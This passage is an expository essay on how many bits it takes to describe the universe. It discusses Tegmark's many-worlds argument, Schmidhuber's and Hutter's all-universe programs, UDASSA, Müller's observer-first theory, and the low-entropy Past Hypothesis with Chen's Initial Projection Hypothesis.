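Tegmark's own example is an experimenter called Angélica, who prepares $n$ silver atoms with their spins pointing up along the $x$-direction and then measures each spin along the $z$-direction. Each result is up or down with equal probability, and she writes 1 for up and 0 for down. Without collapse, the final state is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2^n}}\sum_{x}\;|\text{spins } x\rangle\,|\text{Angélica has written } x\rangle$$

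where the sum runs over all $2^n$ strings of $n$ binary digits and each bracket stands for a state of part of the laboratory.

Let $n$ be a billion. The formula hardly gets longer, because "a billion" is short to write. But there are now $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ branches. In each one Angélica has a record of a billion digits (125 megabytes), and by the counting argument given earlier, almost none of these records has a noticeably shorter description. In one branch she has written a billion 1s, which is easy to describe, but the formula is not specific to that branch.

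If Angélica had measured along the $x$-direction, she would have found "up" every time and learned nothing new. Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, gives a variation that needs only one particle. The experimenter measures its spin alternately along $z$ and $x$, starting with $z$. Each measurement makes the next outcome unpredictable, so a single particle with a very simple starting state produces one random bit per measurement.

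Identifying one's own record among these takes the full billion bits. Whether those bits should count toward the length of a theory of the universe is a separate question from how long the formula is.

### The assumption about the initial state

Tegmark assumes that the initial state is simple rather than deriving it. He writes that it "does not appear particularly outrageous" to suppose that the universe began in something like the vacuum of a theory that includes quantum gravity. He argues that defining a field theory also defines its vacuum, so the initial state would add almost nothing to the laws. But in an expanding universe the theory allows several candidate vacuums, and cosmologists have to choose one. They usually choose the Bunch-Davies vacuum, and stating that choice should take few bits.

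Tegmark's conclusion depends on the assumption that the universe started in a state with a short description. This is a strong assumption, because almost all wave functions lack one. An arbitrary wave function of 300 two-valued spins takes $2^{300}$ numbers to write down, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

Tegmark adds that even if the initial state was complicated, an observer would perceive the universe as more complicated than it is, because the observer's description would include all the complexity of the big bang plus more from branching. This claim is too strong, because an observer sees only a small part of the universe. If the initial state took an enormous number of bits to describe, most of them could concern places and correlations that the observer never encounters.

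Other physicists accept that the initial state was symmetric and conclude that quantum mechanics must be incomplete. *On the quantum origin of the seeds of cosmic structure* argues that the Schrödinger equation cannot turn a perfectly even state into an uneven one, so galaxies could form only if something like a collapse took place. *The Seeds of Cosmic structure as a door to New Physics* lists five possible resolutions, one of which is that a symmetric state still describes our universe today. Tegmark holds this view. He agrees that the Schrödinger equation preserves the symmetry, but argues that the symmetry never has to break because each branch looks uneven from inside.

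The critics also object that nothing in a perfectly even early universe determines which quantity gets measured. Tegmark answers that decoherence favours definite positions because the forces of nature act locally in space. He admits that this locality is an unexplained fact about the laws.

### If only one outcome happens

Other interpretations of quantum mechanics make the same or nearly the same predictions for Angélica's experiment, but they change how many bits it takes to describe the world after a billion tosses.

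| View | What exists after the tosses | Bits needed beyond the laws and a simple initial wave function |
|---|---|---|
| Many worlds | Every possible record | Almost none for the whole |
| Collapse | One record | About a billion, added one toss at a time |
| Bohmian mechanics | Every branch of the wave function, with actual particles in only one | About a billion, contained in the initial positions |
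| Deterministic single world with a pseudorandom start | One record | Perhaps a few thousand |

Tegmark concedes that if the wave function really collapses, his argument fails, because each measurement then adds one bit that nobody could have computed beforehand. *Laws of Physics* (2023) describes the Ghirardi-Rimini-Weber theory, in which the wave function obeys the Schrödinger equation except for random collapses whose probabilities the theory fixes. The laws and the initial state could both have short descriptions in such a world, but they would not determine what happens. *On the intelligibility of the universe* concludes more generally that a universe with real randomness has infinite complexity.

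An infinite universe would not restore the simplicity. In *The Multiverse Hierarchy* (2009), Tegmark writes that if space is infinite and every possible starting arrangement occurs in some region, nobody needs to specify the initial conditions. But an endless series of coin tosses also contains every finite string, and it is still incompressible. The set of all possible regions has a short description, but the order in which a random universe lays them out does not. On the many-worlds view, the wave function includes every order, so none has to be specified.

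Bohmian mechanics keeps the simple wave function and adds particles that always have definite positions. The wave function guides the particles deterministically. In the simplest version of Angélica's experiment, a particle that starts in the top half of its wave packet goes up and one that starts in the bottom half goes down. Her record therefore copies a billion bits that were already in the particles' starting positions.

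Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality*, propose a law of nature requiring the initial positions of particles in Bohmian mechanics to be Martin-Löf random, meaning that they pass every statistical test an algorithm could carry out. Bohmians have long said that these positions were "typical" for the wave function, but haven't agreed on what that means for one actual universe. Barrett and colleagues prove that under this law, any series of measurements that follows a computable plan gives random results with the frequencies quantum mechanics predicts. Someone who knew the exact positions could choose the angle of each measurement to get "up" every time, but no computable plan could do this.

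The proposed law takes only a sentence to state, but it implies that the initial state has no short description. Strictly speaking, it doesn't guarantee that Angélica's particular record is incompressible, because a Martin-Löf random sequence can begin with a billion zeros as long as it is random further on.

Landsman (2022), in *Bohmian mechanics is not deterministic*, argues that a theory shouldn't count as deterministic if it relies on an outside source of randomness to supply the particles' initial positions. This objection concerns the meaning of determinism and doesn't change the number of bits needed to specify those positions.

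A single deterministic world could still be simple if its apparent randomness were fake. Shen (2009), in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability*, first explains why this looks impossible. If we repeatedly double a number between 0 and 1, drop the whole-number part each time, and record whether the result is below one half, the record gives the binary digits of the starting number. More generally, a computable law cannot produce an incompressible record from initial conditions that have a short description. The place and time of the recording cannot supply the complexity either, because specifying a position in the known universe takes far fewer than a million bits.

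But cryptographers have procedures that they believe can stretch a random seed of, say, 1,000 bits into ten billion bits that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Nobody has proved that any procedure can do this, though most experts expect that some can. If so, the world's initial state might take only several thousand bits to describe, in which case every long series of coin tosses would have a short description that observers like us could never find. Even Bohmian particles could start in a state generated this way, though Barrett and colleagues' law would rule out such a start.

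This possibility weakens a later argument by Tegmark. In *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), he supposes that physicists have established that a complete description of our observable universe requires $10^{100}$ bits. He concludes that either the ultimate theory is at least that long, or we live in one of many parallel universes and most of the bits specify which one. The reasoning is valid, but physicists cannot establish the premise because there is no general method for proving that data are complex.

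### Ćirković's objections

The astronomer Milan Ćirković disputed the 1996 argument in *Is the Universe Really So Simple?* (2001). His main physical objection concerns black holes. Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes slowly evaporate by giving off radiation, which seemed not to depend on what had fallen in. If so, different pasts can lead to the same later state, which is impossible under the Schrödinger equation.

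In an email list message, *Re: Cirkovic's paper*, Hal Finney (2002) replied that this puzzle is just as much a problem for other interpretations, and that only a theory of quantum gravity can settle it. Tegmark (2007) cites evidence from string theory that the Schrödinger equation still holds. In certain models, a theory with gravity is equivalent to one without gravity in which information is never lost.

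The objection is weak even if black holes do destroy information. In Hawking's original picture, evaporation turns a wave function into a density matrix according to a fixed rule, so a program that included the rule could still compute the total state. Losing information about what fell in doesn't lengthen the state's description, which would grow only if each black hole produced one outcome at random.

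Ćirković also pointed to effects and thought experiments that bear on whether observers are confined to one branch. Rainer Plaga had suggested that a well-isolated ion stays undivided for a moment after the laboratory around it branches, and that an observer in one branch could use the ion to signal to the other. David Deutsch had imagined a conscious quantum computer that experiences two branches and then recombines them. Tegmark himself had described an experiment in which a quantum event kills or spares the experimenter on each trial. In the surviving branch, the experimenter would always find that he had been spared.

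Finney thought Plaga's signalling was impossible. He also doubted that Deutsch's experiment would convince anyone, since sceptics could accept the result and still deny that the other worlds were real. Experiments so far support him on signalling. In *Experimental limit on non-linear state-dependent terms in quantum theory* (2022), physicists measured a quantum bit and switched on a voltage for one of the two results. They found no trace of that voltage in the runs with the other result, where a trace would have indicated an influence from another branch. *An Improved Bound on Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2024) set a tighter limit on any such influence.

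"Impossible" was too strong a word, though. According to *Quantum observers can communicate across multiverse branches* (2026), standard quantum mechanics permits messages between branches, provided someone has enough control over the whole superposition. Nobody has such control over planets or people. A message between branches would not lengthen the description of the universe, because the same initial state and laws would already determine the message.

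Ćirković's last objection is that Tegmark's hypothesis entails an extreme reductionism, so any argument against reductionism counts against it. The hypothesis does entail reductionism in the sense that biological and social facts must follow from physics in principle. But Tegmark does not claim that anyone could derive biology from the wave function in practice.

Finney concluded that Ćirković had really criticised the many-worlds view, which Tegmark only applied. That is mostly right, but it does not defend the claim that the initial state was simple, since the many-worlds view is equally compatible with a complicated initial state.

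### What Angélica could learn about the whole

Tegmark hoped that observers could test his assumption. Cosmologists could compare maps of galaxies with the microwave background to work out how strong the early fluctuations were at each size, and if the initial conditions were simple enough, "we may even be able to determine them with reasonable accuracy." Cosmologists have since measured the fluctuations' amplitude, $A_s$, and spectral index, $n_s$, and found the simple pattern expected if the universe began in something like a vacuum.

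An observer in one branch can learn these numbers because different parts of the sky act as separate draws from the same distribution. This works badly for the largest patterns, because the sky provides few draws of them. The broadest pattern that cosmologists use in the microwave background is described by only five independent numbers, so even perfect measurements leave its underlying strength uncertain by about 63 percent. Observers in other branches see five different numbers, but we cannot include theirs in our average.

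Angélica can learn the law behind her coin tosses in the same way. Müller uses the theorem that the predictions of Solomonoff induction almost certainly converge to those of any computable law of probability that generates the data. Her record remains incompressible, but she learns that each result has a probability of one half. In unlucky branches, such as the one where she has written a billion 1s, she learns something else. The branches in which the frequency of 1s differs from 50% by more than one percentage point make up less than $10^{-80{,}000}$ of the total.

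An agent who finds that each outcome has probability one half cannot infer from this that the universe as a whole is simple. A theory with collapse gives every record of outcomes the same probability as the many-worlds view does, so her data favour neither.

She also cannot recover the initial state from these measurements. Her results would have followed the same statistics if all the atoms had started with their spins down along $x$, or in an even mixture of up and down along $z$. With more atoms, she could distinguish some of these possibilities by measuring along $x$. The corresponding measurement on the universe would have to make branches with different galaxies and astronomers interfere with one another.

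## A program that runs every universe, and the cost of finding the observer

Tegmark kept the description of the universe short by including every branch of one wave function. In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, Schmidhuber (1997) went further and included every universe that a computer could run. A program that runs all of them may be shorter than any program for our universe alone. But it doesn't specify which universe an observer is in, or where in that universe, and adding this information cancels most of the reduction in length.

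### Running all programs in turn

Schmidhuber assumes that time passes in discrete steps and that a finite number of bits describes the whole state of a universe at each step. Any program on a universal computer can then count as a universe. Its output is a list of states, and the first state on the list is that universe's big bang.

The computer can't run the programs one after another, because many of them never stop and it would never get past the first of these. Schmidhuber's solution is to list the programs, shortest first, and interleave them. Program 1 gets every second step of the computer's time, program 2 gets every second step of what is left, and so on:

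| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that runs | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Program $k$ carries out its $m$th instruction at step $2^{k-1}(2m-1)$, so every moment of every computable universe is eventually computed. Nobody has to check in advance which programs do anything interesting, because a program stuck in a loop uses only its own share of the steps.

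This schedule is extremely slow. If our universe needs a program of 30,000 bits, about $2^{30{,}000}$ programs come before it on the list, and our universe's program gets roughly one of every $2^{2^{30{,}000}}$ steps. Schmidhuber doesn't count this as a defect. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, and the inhabitants can't notice the pauses between their universe's steps, since their clocks are part of the computation.

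The program that runs every universe is short because a universal computer can already run any program it is given. The instructions only have to list the programs and divide the computing steps among them. Schmidhuber concludes that computing all universes takes a shorter program than computing one chosen arbitrarily, because almost all individual histories are incompressible.

Our universe is far from arbitrary, though. If it had short laws, a short initial state and no randomness, a program that runs every universe would be at most a few kilobytes shorter than one that runs only ours. It would be enormously shorter only if our history contains a lot of noise.

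### Noise, and whether it is real

Schmidhuber treats noise as information that the laws don't contain. He describes the wave function as a short formula, but a program that computes only our history would also have to store the outcome of each collapse. The program that runs every universe doesn't store any outcomes, because it also computes the histories in which they came out differently.

Schmidhuber regards Everett's many worlds as a by-product of this scheme. Many separate programs give identical output up to some moment and different output afterwards, so nothing strictly splits. Unlike Tegmark's branches, Schmidhuber's alternative histories do not depend on the Schrödinger equation and would exist even if quantum mechanics were false.

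The scheme leaves out any universe that lasts forever and is truly random, because no finite program can compute its whole history. Each finite stretch of that history is still the output of some program, even if that program just stores it digit by digit.

Schmidhuber also suggested that what looks like noise to us might be the output of a very short algorithm, which could be computing the positions of electrons light years apart. He argued from the universal prior that the program behind our history is probably short, so the future should hold "less than maximal randomness". Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, attributes to him the stronger claim that all apparent physical randomness is pseudorandom. If so, anyone who found the generator could predict every quantum event.

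The universal prior supports short laws much more strongly than pseudorandomness. Suppose a program applies the laws and copies the next bit of its input whenever it needs a quantum outcome. If coin flips supply the input, the chance of getting such a program depends only on the length of the laws and the copying instruction. A pseudorandom universe needs a generator instead of the copying instruction, and each extra bit this adds to the program halves its prior probability. Observing outcomes that pass every test of randomness leaves the odds between the two kinds of program roughly unchanged.

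An experiment could confirm the idea if someone proposed a particular generator. The chance of guessing a hundred fair quantum coin tosses correctly is about $10^{-30}$, so predicting them all would be convincing, and a wrong prediction would rule out that generator. No experiment could refute the general claim, because there would always be other generators to try, including cryptographic ones, if they exist, that no fast test can detect.

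Experiments limit what such a generator could be like. *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2024) cites Bell's theorem, which shows that some correlations between distant measurements cannot come from a local common cause. Particles therefore can't carry their own pseudorandom lists of results. The generator would have to coordinate distant outcomes or determine which measurements the experimenters choose.

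### A theory of everything that predicts nothing

Hutter, who also defined AIXI, objects that a theory can contain a perfect description of our universe and still be useless. He gives an example much simpler than Schmidhuber's. Write the whole numbers in binary, 1, 10, 11, 100, 101, 110 and so on, and join them into one endless string:

$$11011100101110\ldots$$

If a complete, high-resolution film of our universe could be stored as a finite file, that file would appear somewhere in this string, so a program of a few lines would generate our entire universe. But we couldn't use the program to make predictions, because the string also contains a film in which the sun fails to rise tomorrow. We would first have to know where our film is, and stating its position takes about as many bits as the film itself.

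Schmidhuber's program does better, because a universe's position in his list is the program that generates it, which may be short. But finding that program is the same task as finding an ordinary theory of physics. The full description must include both that program and the scheduling routine, so it is slightly longer than the ordinary theory alone.

In most of these universes, an inhabitant couldn't learn anything from experience, even if it knew the position. Schmidhuber shows by counting that for almost all continuations of a history, the shortest program that computes the future from the past is about as long as the future itself. Learning therefore requires a regular universe, but regularity isn't enough. One of his universes outputs only commas, which is as regular as possible but too simple to contain a learner.

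Hutter's remedy is to count the observer's location as part of the theory. Let $q$ be a program that generates a universe, and let $s$ be a program that reads this universe and extracts what one observer sees. To avoid arguments about minds, Hutter takes a video camera as his observer, so that its observations are just a file. Among all pairs that reproduce the observations so far, he selects the one with the smallest total

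$$\ell(q) + \ell(s)$$

where $\ell$ is length in bits. The string of whole numbers has a tiny $q$ and a gigantic $s$, so it loses to ordinary physics.

### What an address costs

Locating an observer in a universe like ours takes very few bits. Hutter estimates that about $3 \times 10^{22}$ stars have ever existed. If the program sorts them by date of formation, 75 bits are enough to identify the sun. Another 3 bits identify the Earth among the eight planets, and 33 more identify one person among seven billion. By this count, moving the Earth from the centre of the solar system adds 3 bits to the description, but the simpler orbits save many times that.

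These figures leave out the instructions for recognising stars and people, which $s$ would also have to include because a program that works with quantum fields has no list of them.

Coordinates avoid this problem. The Planck length, about $1.6 \times 10^{-35}$ metres, is the scale at which physicists expect ordinary ideas of space to fail. The visible universe contains roughly $10^{185}$ cells of this size, and it has lasted about $8 \times 10^{60}$ of the corresponding units of time. That makes about $10^{246}$ cells of space and time, and naming one of them takes

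$$\log_2 10^{246} = 246 \times 3.32 \approx 817 \text{ bits.}$$

| What the description has to specify | Approximate bits |
|---|---|
| The known laws, for a reader who knows quantum field theory | 320 to 420 |
| The known laws as a complete program, by Hutter's guess | 16,000 to 160,000 |
| The sun, the Earth and one person, from sorted lists | 111 |
| One Planck-sized cell of space and time | 817 |
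| The results of a billion quantum coin tosses | 1,000,000,000 |
| Every classical detail of the visible universe, uncompressed | $6 \times 10^{90}$ |

The address of a cell is therefore about twice as long as the bare list of laws and constants, but much shorter than a program for them. It is also far more precise than necessary, since locating a camera doesn't require precision to within a Planck length. The program $s$ must also specify how to read the camera's file after finding the camera. QACI, a plan for aligning AI, similarly has to locate a piece of data inside a simulated universe.

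Specifying a branch takes far more bits than specifying a Planck cell; Angélica's billion tosses alone take more than a million times as many. The last row of the table converts Hartle's $10^{81}$ compact discs into bits. If the initial state was as simple as Tegmark supposes, nearly all the detail those discs would hold came from branching. Some of it may be compressible, but nobody knows how much.

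The position and the branch aren't independent. Tegmark's wave function is the same at every place, so for each branch with an Earth here, there is another with an identical Earth at any other point we choose. If we left out the coordinates and always looked at the same point, specifying the branch would take as many extra bits as we saved, because only a small share of the branches have the right planet there.

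### When the branch drops out of the comparison

A probabilistic theory doesn't say which outcome occurs, so it might seem to avoid the cost of the branch. By Hutter's criterion, it doesn't avoid it if we use it to reproduce the data. Let $Q$ be a program for the probabilities of different universes, $S$ one for the probabilities of what an observer sees in each, and $P(o)$ the resulting probability of the actual observations $o$. The total becomes

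$$\ell(Q) + \ell(S) + \log_2\frac{1}{P(o)}$$

For a billion fair tosses, $P(o)$ is $2^{-1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, so the last term is a billion bits. On the many-worlds view, specifying Angélica's branch takes the same number of bits.

The billion bits cancel when we compare two theories that give the observations the same probability, as a collapse theory and the many-worlds view do. If the probabilities differ, the bits affect the comparison. Suppose 60 percent of a million results are "up". A theory that gives "up" a probability of 60 percent encodes them in about 971,000 bits, while one that gives it 50 percent needs the full million. The first theory can therefore be up to 29,000 bits longer than the second and still give a shorter total description.

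The bits needed to specify past outcomes also cancel when only predicting what comes next, because Solomonoff induction uses the ratio of two weights, and those bits reduce both weights by the same factor.

Tegmark's claim that the whole universe has a short description still holds on this count, but the information he left out of that description is needed to specify where the observer is.

### UDASSA

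UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption", turns these description lengths into probabilities of being a particular observer. The cryptographer Wei Dai came up with it in the late 1990s. The computer scientist Paul Christiano and Finney, who had defended Tegmark against Ćirković, developed it further.

In *Summary of UDASSA*, Finney defines an observer-moment as a slice of an observer's experience too brief to contain any perceptible change. Each observer-moment is a pattern of information, so it has a weight under the universal prior. We should reason as if our present moment were drawn at random in proportion to these weights. Finney suspects that most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs with two parts, one that builds a universe and one that selects an observer in it.

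In simple cases this gives the expected answers. If someone makes a perfect copy of you, your address and the copy's are about equally long, so you each get about the same weight. When you toss a quantum coin, the addresses of the version of you who sees heads and the version who sees tails are each one bit longer than your address before the toss, so each version has half the weight.

The halves are equal because the selecting program chooses branches with the probabilities quantum mechanics assigns, which are the squares of the amplitudes in the wave function. Christiano acknowledged that a program could select branches by some other rule. UDASSA doesn't derive the quantum rule. We accept it, as we accept any other law, because it is short and fits what we see.

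UDASSA's main advantage is that it works in an infinite universe. If infinitely many observers have exactly your experiences, you can't treat yourself as equally likely to be any of them, because infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to one. Under UDASSA, observers with longer addresses get exponentially less weight, so the total stays finite.

Some people hope that this also solves the problem of Boltzmann brains, which are observers that random fluctuations assemble, with false memories, in a sufficiently long-lived universe. In some cosmological theories they vastly outnumber ordinary observers, but their addresses may be so long that even their combined weight is small.

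Dai has since rejected UDASSA. One of his objections is that it assigns weights to moments but not probabilities of moving from one moment to the next. Suppose someone copies you, and an hour later copies the copy. UDASSA gives the three people at the end about equal weight, but it doesn't determine whether your chance of ending up as the original was a half or a third.

### Carlsmith's objections

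The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is open to Solomonoff induction as a model of ideal reasoning but doubts that it tells us much about which observer we are. He points out that nobody has shown that the shortest program for someone's experiences divides into a universe and a selector. A shorter program might mix the two, or produce the experiences in a way nobody has thought of.

Carlsmith also objects to giving identical people unequal weights. Suppose a million identical men are in numbered rooms, and the shortest way to pick one out is to give his room number in binary. The machine Carlsmith uses has three symbols, so each additional symbol divides a man's weight by three. The number 10 is 1010 in binary, three symbols longer than 1, so the man in room 1 gets 27 times the weight of the man in room 10. Carlsmith sees no reason for any of these men to expect a low room number so strongly.

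A bet shows the problem more clearly. You wake once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking. Each time, someone offers you a bet in which you win $30 if you are in room 1 and lose $70 if you are in room 2. The weights give a 75 percent probability that you are in room 1, so your expected gain from each bet appears to be $5. But if you accept both times, you win $30 once and lose $70 once, for a total loss of $40.

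Some inequality is unavoidable when there are infinitely many observers, as defenders can answer, but that doesn't justify a factor of three between two rooms. The choice of computer is also a much bigger problem here than in physics. When two theories make different predictions, data eventually outweigh a ten-bit difference between them. But the men in the rooms all see the same things until they open the door. If a change of computer shortens one man's address by ten bits, he becomes about a thousand times more likely, and no observation before then can correct this.

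Carlsmith's most damaging objection may be that nobody can tell what UDASSA implies. If a coin toss leads to ten people on heads and ninety on tails, one standard theory gives heads a probability of a tenth and another gives it a half. UDASSA's answer depends on the shortest program that selects one of these people, and nobody knows what that program is. Carlsmith also asks why we aren't quarks, since a particle should be easier to specify in the language of physics than a person. Finney answers by considering only objects about as complex as we are. Carlsmith admits that the rival theories also assume we are observers.

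### Starting from the observer

In *Law without law*, Müller reverses the order of explanation by starting with an observer's state and assuming no external world. The state is a finite string of bits that encodes all the observer's memories and present observations. It grows one bit at a time, and Solomonoff induction gives the probability of each new bit. Müller means this probability as a law of nature, so it applies even to an insect that can't calculate anything. If the insect is crawling towards the edge of a table, it has a high probability of experiencing a fall.

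Part of the motivation is that physics doesn't always determine what an observer should expect. In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller imagines a dying patient who has paid a company to scan his brain and simulate him on a computer. Physics can predict what will happen to the body and the computer, but the patient wants to know whether he will wake up in the simulation. Müller's law would at least provide an answer, since it assigns a probability to every possible next state.

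He first proves that regularities tend to persist. Suppose every bit so far has fitted a pattern, and a program of 100 bits continues that pattern forever. The probability that the pattern holds for any length of time is never less than $2^{-100}$, so it can't keep shrinking by a fixed fraction at each step. At each future step, there is some chance that the pattern breaks if it has held until then. His proof implies that these chances add up to at most $100 \ln 2$, or about 69. The chance therefore exceeds 1 percent on fewer than 7,000 steps, however long the pattern lasts.

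Müller's main theorem covers any computable law $\mu$ that gives probabilities for the observer's next bit. The observer's chances converge to those given by $\mu$ with a probability of at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$. This program runs a process and reads the observer's state out of it with what he calls a "locator function". An observer who discovers the process can use it to make predictions, and may call it the external world. The process takes in random bits as it runs, so its program doesn't have to list the outcomes of quantum events.

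The theorem guarantees less than this description suggests. The lower limit on the probability is about one in a thousand for a law of 10 bits, but $2^{-30{,}000}$ for a law of 30,000 bits. Müller doesn't know whether the chances are certain to converge to some computable law. He expects that something like this happens in general, and much of his account assumes it.

He also argues that the observer will seem to live in a world that had a beginning. A short program starts in a simple state, and its state becomes more complex as it runs, so an observer who calculates backwards should find simpler and simpler states, back to something like a big bang. If so, short laws and a short initial state both follow from one assumption about the observer. But this step is an argument by analogy, because the theorem covers only the probabilities of the observer's own records, and a program could generate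 those probabilities without computing the history of a universe from past to future.

Müller treats Boltzmann brains differently from UDASSA. Finney counts every copy of an observer, so he needs the brains to have long addresses. For Müller, what comes next depends only on the observer's present state, not on how many places that state occurs in. He concludes that you should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many exist.

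Sienicki (2024), in *Algorithmic Idealism I*, cautions that these results come from a mathematical model in which observers never forget anything. Real observers forget constantly, and Müller regards extending the model to allow for this as an open problem. Some of the predictions would also be hard to test, because only the person who wakes up in a simulation could check them. In McQueen and Müller (2026), *Realism about the external world*, the philosopher Kelvin McQueen argues against Müller that there is a fundamental physical world. They disagree about whether Müller's model is coherent and whether it resolves the Boltzmann brain paradox.

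The dispute affects what it means to infer the initial conditions. In the earlier Rule 30 example, the universe starts with a second black cell $10^{100}$ places away, but its inhabitant concludes that there was only one. On a realist view, the inhabitant is wrong about the start row and will find out after $10^{100}$ steps. On Müller's view, the start row is only part of a model for predicting the inhabitant's records. Nothing outside those records makes the single-cell model false, and the records will most likely keep fitting it.

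## The low-entropy beginning as a simple law

Müller argued that observers who calculate backwards should find simpler and simpler states. Since the 1890s, physicists have had a different reason to think the universe began in a special state. Ice melts in warm water and gas spreads through a room, but nobody sees either process run in reverse. The usual explanation requires the universe to have started with very low entropy. Such a start can be extremely improbable and still be described in one line, although that line usually leaves most details of the initial state unspecified.

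### Microstates and macrostates

A microstate is a complete description of a system, such as the position and velocity of every atom in a box of gas. A macrostate is a set of microstates that look alike on a large scale, with the same density, pressure and temperature. The entropy of a macrostate is the logarithm of its size:

$$S = k_B \log W$$

Here $W$ is the number of microstates, and Boltzmann's constant $k_B$ only sets the units. In classical physics, positions and velocities vary continuously, so $W$ is a volume in the space of possible states. In quantum theory, a microstate is a wave function and a macrostate is a subspace. A subspace is a set of wave functions that contains every combination of its members. $W$ is the dimension of the subspace, which is the number of independent wave functions needed to build all the others.

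*Quantum Mechanics in a Time-Asymmetric Universe* (Chen, 2018) gives the example of a box with $10^{23}$ atoms, whose macrostates differ in the percentage of atoms in the left half. The macrostate with 49 to 51 percent contains almost all the microstates. By the statistics of coin tosses, the other macrostates together contain less than one part in $10^{10^{18}}$. A gas that starts entirely on the left spreads out because it is spread out in nearly all the microstates available to it.

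The same reasoning also applies to the past, because the known laws work equally well in both directions of time, apart from small exceptions in particle physics that don't block the inference. Dorst's *Does the Best System Need the Past Hypothesis?* considers a half-melted ice cube in a glass of water. The reasoning correctly predicts that the ice will be more melted in a few minutes, but it also implies that the ice was more melted a few minutes ago and froze by chance. Applied to the whole universe, it implies that our memories and photographs arose from random fluctuation, as a Boltzmann brain's memories would.

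The philosopher David Albert's remedy is the Past Hypothesis, the postulate that the universe began in a particular macrostate of very low entropy. Given that start, the half-melted ice almost certainly came from a freezer. A tiny minority of the microstates in that macrostate lead to falling entropy, so Albert also needs a Statistical Postulate, under which every microstate in the macrostate is equally likely. He and the philosopher Barry Loewer call these two postulates, together with the ordinary laws, the Mentaculus, after a "probability map" of the universe in a Coen brothers film.

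### One part in 10^(10^123)

The early universe had low entropy, although it was hot and almost perfectly uniform, because a uniform distribution of matter is far from equilibrium when gravity dominates. Wallace (2023), in *The local quantum vacuum as the Past Hypothesis*, illustrates this with a thin gas in an enormous box. A uniform gas stays uniform if its particles repel each other, but if they attract each other, any clump above a certain size grows exponentially.

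In 1989 the physicist Roger Penrose estimated how special the universe's low-entropy beginning was. Matter reaches its highest entropy by collapsing into a black hole, whose entropy grows with the square of its mass. A black hole made from the roughly $10^{80}$ protons and neutrons in the visible universe would have an entropy of about $10^{123}$, in units of $k_B$, so the number of possible microstates is around $10^{10^{123}}$. The early universe had an entropy of only about $10^{88}$, nearly all of it in radiation. Its macrostate therefore contained about $10^{10^{88}}$ microstates, or about one part in $10^{10^{123}}$ of the possibilities.

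A state can be very improbable without being complex. If a coin toss decides whether each cell in a row of a thousand is black or white, the chance that all of them are white is one in $2^{1000}$, yet "all white" is about the shortest description a row can have.

Penrose himself proposed a very short description of the beginning. In general relativity, the matter at a point fixes only part of the curvature of spacetime there. The rest is the Weyl curvature, which includes gravitational waves and the tidal stretching caused by distant masses, and it grows as matter clumps together. Penrose's Weyl curvature hypothesis is that

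$$C_{abcd} = 0$$

at any initial singularity, where $C_{abcd}$ is the Weyl curvature. One line thus excludes all but a minute fraction of the possible beginnings. It can't be the whole story, because quantum theory doesn't allow a perfectly smooth geometry, and physicists have no agreed quantum version.

Other special beginnings might need very long descriptions. Superdeterminism is an attempt to avoid the faster-than-light influences suggested by Bell's theorem. It assumes that the initial state correlated the particles with the experimenters' later choices of what to measure. Chen (2020) argues in *Bell's Theorem, Quantum Probabilities, and Superdeterminism* that this may require an extremely complex initial condition, and that a theory with such a condition deserves a much lower prior probability than its rivals.

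### What the Past Hypothesis leaves open

Even a perfectly precise Past Hypothesis would not specify the microstate. Picking one of $W$ microstates takes $\log_2 W$ bits, which is the entropy in different units. For the visible part of the early universe, that is about $10^{88}$ bits. An arbitrary wave function needs far more, one number for each of the subspace's dimensions, of which there are about $10^{10^{88}}$.

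By the earlier counting argument, almost none of the microstates that are equally likely under the Statistical Postulate has a description much shorter than $10^{88}$ bits. So although the Mentaculus is a short theory, the exact initial state of the universe it describes almost certainly has a very long description.

Even the macrostate might not have a short description. Dorst mentions a worry, from the philosophers Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender, that the Past Hypothesis becomes massively complex once someone defines "low entropy" in terms of particles. Wallace's example of a gas suggests that such a definition can be short. He gives each particle a random position in the box and a random momentum drawn from a bell curve. This takes one formula that doesn't mention macrostates, and it almost certainly produces a gas spread evenly through the box.

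### The Initial Projection Hypothesis

Chen's proposal leaves no microstate to choose. The initial state of the universe is a density matrix instead of a wave function:

$$\hat W(t_0) = \frac{I_{PH}}{\dim \mathcal{H}_{PH}}$$

$\mathcal{H}_{PH}$ is the subspace picked out by the Past Hypothesis, and $\dim \mathcal{H}_{PH}$ is its dimension. The projection $I_{PH}$ keeps the part of any wave function that lies in this subspace and discards the rest. Dividing by the dimension makes the probabilities add up to one. Chen calls this proposal for the initial state the Initial Projection Hypothesis.

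For example, ten spins that can each be up or down have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. If the "Past Hypothesis" is that the first five are up, 32 combinations remain for the other five, and a wave function in the subspace needs a number for each of them. Chen's density matrix is a table with 1,024 rows and columns that has 1/32 in 32 places on its diagonal and 0 everywhere else. This means that the first five spins are up and the others are in an even mixture. With a thousand spins, of which the first 500 are up, a wave function needs $2^{500}$ numbers, but the description of the density matrix hardly gets longer.

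Knowing the subspace is the same as knowing its projection, so the initial state is exactly as simple as the subspace. Later states are simple too. The density matrix changes according to the von Neumann equation,

$$i\hbar\,\frac{d\hat W}{dt} = [\hat H, \hat W],$$

which extends the Schrödinger equation to density matrices ($\hat H$ represents the energy). As in Tegmark's argument, a program for the state at any time needs only the initial state, the laws and the time.

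The formula is short partly because $\mathcal{H}_{PH}$ is a label for something nobody can yet write down. Chen expects it to have a simple description, perhaps a quantum version of Penrose's Weyl curvature hypothesis, but has not shown this. He also assumes its dimension is finite, since the formula would otherwise divide by infinity. One quantum version of the hypothesis, by the physicists Abhay Ashtekar and Brajesh Gupt, allows an infinite-dimensional set of initial wave functions, and Chen doesn't know whether his method would work there.

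### Density matrices as fundamental

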